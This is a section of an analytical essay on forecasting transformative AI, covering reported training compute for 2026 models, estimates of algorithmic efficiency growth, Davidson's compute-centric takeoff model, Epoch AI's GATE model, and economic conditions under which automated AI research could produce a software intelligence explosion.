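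*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

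Anthropic had been asking lawmakers since June to lower the compute threshold in AI regulation to 10^25 FLOP, so the disclosure supports a position it already held. The disclosure also provides first-hand information about a number that outsiders had been guessing. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models to have used more, and he uses a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.

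Forecasts had assumed that training compute would grow much faster. In the Direct Approach's central run, spending and hardware bring the largest training run to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. That is about 26 times the level that most Claude models stayed below and nearly nine times Nesov's guess. Another company may have trained a larger model, but evidently not all of the best public models of 2026 needed a run that large.

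Whether this puts the forecast behind schedule depends on the algorithms. The central run reaches 10^28.4 effective FLOP in 2026, measured in 2023 methods. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, after three years of algorithmic progress, comes to:

- 10^27.0 at the central run's own 0.34 OOM a year
- 10^27.4 at threefold a year
- 10^28.3 at sixfold a year

With sixfold progress, the forecast was almost exactly right about effective compute, because its two errors cancelled out. With threefold progress it is 1 OOM behind, which is about a year of growth in that model. The disclosure also makes the higher rate more likely. If outsiders overestimated the compute behind recent models more than they did for older ones, they gave chips credit that belonged to better methods. Suppose their estimates were right at the start of a three-year period and three times too high at the end. The sixfold rate would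 then really have been 8.7. (An error of the same proportion in every year would change nothing.)

Kaplan's data also show that much of the progress does not appear in pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A forecast that converts compute into loss, and loss into competence, would wrongly rank GPT-4.5 above o3. By contrast, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while progress on measures of capability has not sped up to match. Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree about why.

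### Whether the gains depend on scale

All the rates in the table assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In the formula with time added, the coefficients therefore improve while the exponents α and β stay fixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested this assumption by letting the exponents change over the years too. The exponents barely changed, and a version in which all progress came through them predicted new data about as well as one with no algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, adopted the assumption because they had too little data to test it.

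Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead of fitting past results. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far below the 22,000-fold gain.

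They then trained both LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a poor level of performance to 29-fold at a better one, because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between network size and data gives a further 3.7-fold gain, which also depends on scale. The total gain is 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it when measured in orders of magnitude. At 10^16 FLOP, the total would be only about twentyfold.

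The largest of these networks had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues checked that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. They did not test reinforcement learning or anything introduced after 2023. Their overall estimate of a 3,360-fold gain over eleven years works out to 2.1 times a year, not far from the 2.5 implied by the older estimate of 22,000-fold. The main disagreement is about whether progress would have continued at that rate if training runs had stopped growing.

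Their other finding is that the measured growth in efficiency depends on the baseline, which matters for any forecast that states its requirement in terms of a particular year's methods. One example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The Direct Approach counts from 2023, when developers already used transformers, so a rate measured against the networks of 2012 includes growth in the transformer's advantage that the 2023 baseline already reflects.

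*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns the argument into a pair of equations. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms A by training compute T to get capability, C = A × T. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well lifts capability to 10,000. The paper accepts that Gundlach and colleagues have refuted the usual model, but offers another explanation for their findings. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they knew that compute was growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for different methods.

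Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much the measurements overstate progress at constant compute. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times (0.52 orders of magnitude). But if the company had used the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, which is a gain at constant compute of 2.5 times (0.40 orders of magnitude).

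Davidson thinks the real bias is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, during which compute grows little. He is guessing about private data, which he asks companies to publish. His argument also doesn't apply to estimates that use a 2012 baseline, because compute grew enormously between 2012 and the later measurement.

If training runs stopped growing, however, progress would probably fall by less than 88%. A method that works best at large scale still brings a large gain when it is found, provided that companies already train at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer already improved efficiency by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. With constant compute, the advantage of known methods would stop growing, and researchers might overlook some new methods that only help in larger runs. Anthropic's results below 10^26 FLOP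 suggest that researchers can still find many improvements without larger runs, though 10^26 FLOP is thousands of times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated.

Algorithms may also depend on compute through experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

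(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times as much compute for experiments, with the same researchers, would speed up progress 2.8 times. Doubling the researchers with the same compute would speed it up only 1.5 times. These figures rest on assumed exponents, but Kaplan also describes experiments using much of the compute that final training runs no longer need. If so, limiting the size of a single run would do little to slow algorithmic progress, and a company-wide chip shortage would slow it much more.

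### Ten years of efficiency gains

From the end of 2026 to the end of 2036 is ten years, so the gain in orders of magnitude (OOM) is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If efficiency triples each year, the gain is 10 × 0.477, or about 4.8 OOM. These figures exclude any speed-up from AI doing the research itself.

Modellers often cap the total gain in algorithmic efficiency, because no method can train a capable system with almost no compute. The Direct Approach's median cap is 5.2 orders of magnitude above the 2023 level. By the end of 2026, efficiency would have risen by 0.9 orders of magnitude if it doubled each year, 1.4 if it tripled and 2.3 if it grew sixfold.

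| Gain per year | OOM gained by the end of 2036, no ceiling | OOM gained with the ceiling | Ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.0 | 3.0 | After 2036 |
| Threefold | 4.8 | 3.8 | Late 2034 |
| Sixfold | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2030 |

If the total possible gain is fixed, the fastest rate of past growth leaves the smallest gain for the next ten years, because at that rate nearly half of the total has already been achieved.

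If the largest training run stayed at 10^26 FLOP through 2036, only algorithmic progress could raise effective compute. If efficiency doubled every year, effective compute would reach 10^29.9 FLOP in 2023 terms by the end of 2036, more than 2 OOM short of the Direct Approach's central requirement of 10^32.2. It would meet that requirement at the end of 2036 if efficiency tripled every year, and around the end of 2031 if efficiency grew sixfold every year. With the ceiling on efficiency gains, effective compute could not pass 10^31.2 at any rate of improvement, and the largest run would have to grow at least tenfold to close the gap.

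If most gains need larger training runs, the first half of that calculation is too high. On the most pessimistic reading of Gundlach and colleagues' results, only the 12% of progress that works equally well at every scale would continue. Ten years of progress would then add 0.6 OOM, instead of the 4.8 OOM implied by the threefold annual rate.

The ceiling has much less evidence behind it than the rates do. Raising the yearly gain from threefold to sixfold without changing the ceiling cuts the remaining gains from 3.8 OOM to 2.9. But unexpectedly fast progress is a reason to think the ceiling estimate was too low. If 5.2 OOM still remained at the end of 2026, sixfold yearly growth could continue until the second half of 2033.

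## Simulating compute, investment and automation: Davidson's model and GATE

In the Direct Approach, spending and algorithmic progress follow past trends regardless of what AI can do. In Davidson's 2023 model, both can speed up as AI improves, even before it can do the hardest tasks.

### From effective compute to a share of tasks

Davidson uses two numbers to connect compute with work. One is the compute required for AI that can readily perform every cognitive task. His median is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he adapted the distribution around it, with small changes, from Cotra's comparisons with biology. The Direct Approach's central requirement is 10^32.2 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year from 2020 to 2023, Davidson's median is equivalent to 10^34.6 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, about 250 times the Direct Approach's figure.

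The other number is the effective compute gap, the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can perform them all. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark at 10^32 FLOP, but he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to 100%, which suggests a gap of about 5 OOM. In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, and extrapolating that relationship far beyond the data suggests only 1 or 2 OOM. The gap could exceed 5 OOM if the last tasks need training in which each attempt takes weeks instead of seconds, but it could hardly exceed 9, because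 Davidson thought AI trained with 10^27 effective FLOP would still fall short of 20% of tasks.

The program calculates the rest of the curve from these two numbers. With the default values, AI automates no tasks below 10^30 effective FLOP, 5% at 10^30.6, 50% at 10^33.7 and 100% at 10^36.

### Investment before and after "wake-up"

Investment grows at its old pace until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. At this point, which Davidson calls "wake-up", companies and governments realise how much AI could be worth. In the central run, wake-up comes around 2034. After that:

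- The largest training run takes a growing share of the world's computing, which adds about 0.3 OOM a year until the share reaches a cap.
- World spending on computing doubles about every three years, adding a further 0.1 OOM a year.
- Inputs to hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar.
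- Labour in software research grows by 25% a year instead of about 20%. Each doubling of cumulative spending brings 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

Together these add about 0.7 OOM a year at first, and 0.4 once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the chips. Both rates are below the Direct Approach's 1 OOM a year. In most measurements at the time, algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years, but Davidson assumed 2.5 years because he expected progress towards AGI to be slower than progress on narrow problems. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

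Crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude would take about 12 years with human investment alone, but about five years if AI also does a growing share of the research.

### The central run and the probability for 2036

With every input set to its best guess, AI in Davidson's model can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks around 2036 and all of them around 2040. A late addition to the model lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think. Without it, full automation comes in 2044. Davidson calculates that by the time anyone could train AGI, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it. He thinks that using some of that power to get the same work out of a weaker system might cut the necessary training run by one to three orders of magnitude.

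Davidson ran 10,000 simulations to estimate probabilities. He replaced any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research with a new one. He then repeated the simulations with a much lower compute requirement, because many people thought his was too high.

| | Median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs reach full automation by | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
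| 20% by | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% by | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% by | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| Probability by the end of 2036 (interpolated) | 32% | 60% |
| The same, if it has not happened by the end of 2026 | 29% | 55% |

The interpolation spreads probability evenly between the published dates, but probability accumulates faster in the earlier years, so the true values are probably slightly higher. The figures are also for AI able to do all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter threshold than TAI. Davidson assumed that such AI needs ten times as much training compute as TAI, so the same simulations would give TAI a higher probability by 2036.

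The compute requirement affects the date more than anything else. In runs without the option of longer thinking, Davidson found that a requirement of 10^33 FLOP led to full automation in 2038, 10^36 in 2044 and 10^39 in 2050. Each additional order of magnitude therefore delays full automation by about two years. The forecast depends heavily on Cotra's distribution, which Davidson's simulation does not test.

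### New inputs in 2025

A 2025 re-parameterisation of the model raised the assumed growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, because Epoch AI had found that physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. It also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The lower requirement is based on what AI could already do. The best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had used roughly 10^27 effective FLOP. The update assumes they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's curve has about 6 OOM between 1% and 100% of tasks, so about 5.3 OOM remained to reach 100%.

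| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by five or six years, and the lower requirement alone by eight. Together they bring it forward by eleven or twelve years, less than the sum of the two, because each order of magnitude cut from the requirement saves less time when effective compute is growing quickly.

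The update also describes three scenarios from a separate spreadsheet, with an average date of 2030 for full automation. In this spreadsheet, growth in spending and algorithms can slow down, and AI gives no help with research until about a year before full automation. The central scenario reaches it in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive scenario's date, the end of 2026, has proved wrong. The conservative scenario still reaches full automation around 2035, although it assumes that the systems of 2024 could do only 1% of research tasks, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, algorithms improve by only 50% a year, and growth in physical compute falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s.

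That conservative date is less robust than it looks because it depends on AI greatly speeding up research. At those growth rates, effective compute reaches only about 10^31 FLOP by 2035, and a burst of research by AI itself has to supply the remaining 3 or 4 orders of magnitude in about a year. Without the burst, effective compute would grow little more than twofold a year and take around a decade to close that gap. Anyone who doubts that AI can speed up research that much therefore has no reason to accept 2035 as a late date.

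The growth figure has held up fairly well. At 12-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise from 10^27 FLOP in late 2024 to 10^29.2 in late 2026. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP training run equals 10^29.1 FLOP of effective compute if efficiency has grown sixfold a year since 2022. If efficiency has only tripled each year, it equals 10^27.9, more than a year behind the projection.

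The new requirement is harder to defend because it depends almost entirely on the width of the curve. The guess of 2.5% hardly affects it, since assuming 1% instead raises the requirement only to 5 × 10^32 FLOP. Someone who still believes the requirement is 10^36 FLOP can accept that AI did 2.5% of research tasks at 10^27 FLOP and conclude that the remaining tasks are spread over 9 orders of magnitude instead of 5.3.

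History gives some support to that reading. In a companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and that more than 80% of the cognitive tasks they did may since have been automated with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate many tasks where memory, speed and plentiful training data help, while remaining far from automating the others.

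But recent evidence suggests AI has moved well beyond the first few percent. In the same essay, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. By that conversion, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues drew from METR's estimates means AI now does nearly 40% of those tasks at one leading company. The update's central scenario had 20% or more automated by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. Davidson's original curve fits this evidence much less well. With threefold yearly progress since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP is worth 10^28.9 in 2020 terms, too little to automate anything. Even with sixfold progress, it is worth 10^30.7, enough to automate about 6% of tasks in the wider economy. Research tasks are somewhat easier to automate in the model, and Davidson calls his conversion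 a massive uncertainty, but the mismatch is large enough to count against a requirement of 10^36 FLOP with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

### Objections to the automation curve

Oddly, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks in Davidson's model can make early automation arrive sooner. If a forecaster raises that requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32, AI reaches 6% automation, and investment accelerates, about two and a half years earlier in the simulation.

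One critic traced this to a few lines of code. The program calculates the requirement for each share of tasks as

requirement for x% = R / G^(k/7)

where R is the requirement for all tasks and G is the gap, written as a multiple. The constant k is 4 for half of all tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10% and 9.5 for 5%. With R = 10^36 and G = 10^4, AI can do 5% of tasks at 10^30.6 FLOP. With R = 10^39 and G = 10^7, it can do them at 10^29.5. Stretching the curve above 20% also stretches it below, which makes the easiest tasks about ten times cheaper to automate.

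Davidson defends the curve's shape by arguing that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they are probably bunched below it too. This is reasonable if one cause, such as general variety in the difficulty of work, spreads out the whole curve, but not if the cause affects only the hardest tasks, such as a need for very long training on year-long projects. Davidson also chose the shape partly for convenience, and he expected the real distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as that from 20% to 100%.

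The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks no longer depended on the gap. After that change, making the last tasks harder did not affect when wake-up happened, and the time from 20% to full automation rose from 8.6 years to 11. Another test assumed that a single technique could take AI from 20% to 100% automation, so both levels needed 10^32 FLOP. Compared with the default, full automation came slightly over a year earlier in Davidson's version and 3.4 years earlier in the rewritten one.

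Differences of two or three years change the 2036 probability only moderately. If every run in Davidson's main set of simulations reached full automation three years later, the probability by the end of 2036 would fall from 32% to 24%. By contrast, lowering the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 raises it from 32% to 60%.

The critic's broader objection is that some inputs move together. Davidson concluded that, for a fixed requirement, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI starts helping with research earlier. On that reasoning, a sceptic who explains today's automation with a 9 OOM gap should expect an earlier date, even with a requirement of 10^36. But whatever makes the gap wide may also make AI less useful in research. If organisations find it hard to fit AI into their work, for example, the tasks left to people will hold up everything else, and there may be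 little demand for AI that needs expensive thinking time. When the critic widened the gap to 7 OOM, strengthened those bottlenecks and removed the option of longer thinking, the date moved later.

Davidson's 10,000 simulations include correlations between inputs, such as the requirement and the gap, so the objection applies more to conclusions drawn from changing one setting at a time than to his probabilities. He still had to choose those correlations by judgement.

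Another difficulty is that people may take up new kinds of work that AI can't do while it is learning to do the old ones. Davidson suggests including these new tasks in the compute requirement. The critic replies that the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives, which is what the model is supposed to calculate. This matters less for a forecast of TAI, because AI that could do all the cognitive work of 2020 would already be transformative, even if people had moved on to new work.

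There is also reason to doubt the original median of 2043, because many of the model's sixteen main parameters and about fifty others are guesses. A modeller who gets a strange date is likely to revise the guesses until the date looks sensible, and 2043 was close to what many forecasters already believed in 2023. The published parameters at least let others check how the date changes with new data, as the 2025 update did.

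### GATE: investment chosen by a planner

Davidson described his assumptions about investment as hacky, and companies' spending has not matched them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute was already growing three- or fourfold a year by 2026, long before the wake-up in his central run. Epoch AI's *GATE* replaces his fixed rule with a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker acting for the whole world. The planner chooses how to divide each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software, and how to divide computing power between training AI and running it.

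The planner picks the path that maximises the total value of consumption over time:

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption, β is the rate at which people discount the future (5% a year by default) and g is population growth. The parameter η, set at 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Giving up consumption now to invest is worthwhile if it increases later consumption enough, and full automation increases later consumption greatly.

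Epoch AI's documentation sets the requirement for full automation at 10^36.5 effective FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) above the largest training run in 2025, which is set at 5 × 10^25. About 10% of tasks are automated at the start, and this share stays constant until effective compute reaches about 10^30.5. Each further OOM then automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Longer thinking can also substitute for training, with every 2 OOM of extra compute per task replacing 1 OOM of training, up to a limit of 2.5 OOM of training.

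Progress at the starting rates would not close the gap by 2036. Over twelve years, hardware and software would add about 4.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) and longer thinking 2.5, leaving 4.1 OOM still to cover. Using all the computing power available for AI in 2025 for training would provide about 2.3 OOM. The last 1.8 OOM, a factor of more than sixty, would have to come from more chips or faster research. Both cost money, so the model's dates depend heavily on how much the planner is willing to spend.

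Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner in the default run invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI estimated actual spending in 2024 at around $200 billion. In the same run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this rate extremely unlikely, and the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were astonished by it.

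The planner invests so much because it is certain that AI will eventually automate every task, and because companies need not worry about competitors copying their research. Workers displaced by AI also move at once to tasks that still need people. Epoch offers three optional settings that relax these assumptions. The first has investors assign a 50% chance to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks, the second lets companies capture only part of the value of their research, and the third prevents workers from changing tasks at all. Potlogea and Ho found that the first two reduced initial investment only from 24% of output to about 15%. With all three, the economy still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

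Growth comes this early because of how Epoch AI combines the work done on different tasks. The total is

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where T_i is the work done on task i by people and AI. The default value of ρ is −0.65. A negative value means that tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on one holds back the total. Suppose AI can do unlimited work on 30% of tasks and all workers move to the other 70%. Total effective labour rises to 0.7^(1/ρ) / 0.7, or about 2.5 times its original level, even though people still do most kinds of work. If AI can do 70% of tasks, it rises about 21-fold.

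The economist Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, thought its treatment of these bottlenecks was one of its strengths. His main doubt was about holding ρ constant. An AI that starts by doing routine work for an experienced employee may later supervise or replace that employee, so the way people and machines depend on each other would change during the period the model covers. He also noted that *GATE* leaves out new tasks that AI may create for people, such as taking part in trials of drugs the AI develops.

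Other omissions could make *GATE*'s forecasts too fast or too slow. The model leaves out data, so it may be too optimistic about tasks for which examples are scarce or expensive to collect. It assumes that software alone can fully replace manual workers, which in practice would require robots. It also ignores regulation and competition between AI companies. In the other direction, it leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which would make growth faster. Robots, regulation and research outside computing mainly affect economic growth, while a shortage of data could delay the capability itself and therefore TAI.

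*GATE* does not give a probability for 2036. Its default run follows a single path, and Epoch advises against reading the results as precise predictions. According to the model's announcement, even with modest returns to research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. That result assumes the world invests as the model's planner does. Real companies have invested far less than the planner and far more than Davidson assumed, so neither model's investment path is a good guide to the next ten years.

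The requirement in Epoch AI's documentation also needs correcting, because the documentation uses the 10^36.5 figure from Cotra's report without converting it. Her estimates are in terms of 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE measures efficiency from 2025. If efficiency tripled each year in between, the same requirement would be about 10^34.1 in 2025 terms.

The correction matters because the model leaves out a physical limit on training. By default, Epoch caps future gains in software efficiency at four orders of magnitude. With software at that cap and the maximum benefit from longer thinking, a requirement of 10^36.5 still calls for a training run of 10^30 physical FLOP. *GATE* cites research finding that the time taken to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. With the converted requirement, the same calculation gives 10^27.6 FLOP, which is below that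 range.

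## How partly automated research speeds up full automation

In both Davidson's simulation and *GATE*, AI that automates part of AI research speeds up the development of AI that can automate more of it. Some of the gain is lost at each step of this feedback loop, so researchers may work many times faster while AI as a whole improves only twice as fast.

### From automated tasks to better algorithms

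As in *GATE*, the tasks left to people limit how much automation helps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to AI research, using *GATE*'s value for how well one task substitutes for another. If AI can do unlimited work on a share f of the tasks, total labour can rise to at most (1 − f)^(−2.56) times its original level. That limit is 6 when AI does half of the tasks and about 370 when it does 90%, so most of the potential speed-up comes from automating the last tasks.

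Researchers also need compute for experiments. Greenblatt's formula for software progress combines labour and compute in the standard form that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour from people and AI together, and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights (γ = 0.5), quadrupling labour doubles research effort. Enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

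A more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), drops that last assumption:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula. If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed supply of compute caps research effort. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, for example, adding labour can raise effort at most 32-fold. Some economists instead use the elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

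Research effort then has to produce better algorithms. Most models of this step adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × F^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 or less because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. For A to grow at a steady rate, research effort must grow too. The growth rate of A divided by that of research effort is then r = λ/β, the return to research. If r is 1, efficiency keeps tripling each year only if research effort also triples each year.

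### From labour uplift to overall progress

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work. If labour and compute have equal weights and λ is 1, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the uplift, so a company needs a fourfold uplift to double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

The effect on overall progress is even smaller, because effective compute also grows through larger training runs. If algorithms supply half of that growth, doubling their rate of improvement makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. To double the rate of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which takes a ninefold uplift.

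Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, converts faster capability progress into a labour uplift for Anthropic, where METR had found capabilities improving at about twice their earlier rate. She assumes that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, and squares this to get an uplift of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She describes a tenfold uplift as giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less because they would get in each other's way.

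Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and the equation above suggests that her allowance for ideas getting harder to find may be too small. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, r is 1, and a fourfold uplift doubles that growth rate. After six months, efficiency is 1.7 times higher than it would otherwise have been, so research effort must also be 1.7 times higher to sustain the doubled growth rate. If labour has half the weight, that requires three times as much labour. The uplift must therefore rise from 4 to 12 in six months and to 36 in a year, unless compute for experiments also grows faster than before.

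The table shows how much faster algorithms improve when an uplift first arrives, before new ideas become harder to find. Labour and compute have equal weights. The last column uses the Cobb–Douglas result and assumes that algorithms supply half of normal progress.

| Labour uplift | Algorithmic progress, Cobb–Douglas | Algorithmic progress, ρ = −0.2 | Algorithmic progress, ρ = −0.4 | Overall progress, Cobb–Douglas |
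|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2.0× | 1.9× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.4× | 2.1× |
| 100× | 10× | 6.0× | 3.9× | 5.5× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 4.9× | 16× |

The choice of formula makes little difference up to about a tenfold uplift, but at a thousandfold uplift it changes the answer by a factor of six.

### When software progress can sustain itself

Once AI can do all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many copies a company can run. Twice the efficiency means twice as many copies on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. Whether progress then accelerates without more chips depends on how labour combines with compute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for each case:

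- If labour can readily replace compute (σ above 1), r must be greater than 1.
- In the Cobb–Douglas case, r must be greater than 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights.
- If the two are complements (σ below 1), β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

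*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, the research group that publishes Davidson's later work, estimates r by comparing the pace of software progress with growth in the number of researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Tadepalli collects other central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. All but the chess estimate exceed the threshold of 1 and none exceeds 2, so the weight on compute matters as much as the measured return.

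These estimates assume full automation. Tadepalli finds that while people still do some of the tasks, AI must take over those tasks fast enough, or people will slow the work. The compute needed to run AI must also fall fast enough, or the company will spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks. The returns on new abilities and on running efficiency must both exceed 1, and Tadepalli's central estimates for them are 3.45 and 1.07.

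Both did so in 49% of simulated draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could only make an explosion harder. The result depends mainly on how fast running efficiency grows. The model's central input is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 2.4-fold for research staff. The return would be about 1.3 if running efficiency tripled each year, but 0.8 if it only doubled, in which case progress would slow down.

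The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a more pessimistic forecast for this stage. It focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In its median case, if only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests the loop against present-day data. With r at about 1, progress can sustain itself only if research effort rises by at least 15% for every extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. The index rose 16 points between the Claude model of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain was about 9% a point. Even that overstates the rise in research effort, because research also depends on compute.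 If compute has half the weight, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, which is about 4% a point. Both figures are below 15%, but they are averages over the whole period and hide any recent increase. The paper argues that the gain per point is probably rising.

Progress can keep accelerating without becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. For progress to become infinite in finite time, developers would have to shorten the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop, rapidly towards zero. If each new system takes six months to train and test, only twenty generations fit between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036, though that could still be more than enough for TAI.

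### The compute bottleneck

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, so past some point a larger or cleverer workforce would be waiting for the same chips. Epoch AI supported this argument with an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. That corresponds to ρ = −0.4 and, with equal weights on labour and compute, limits algorithmic progress to about six times its present speed.

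Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research. They collected data on staff, wages and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 company-year observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a company responds by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably substitutes.

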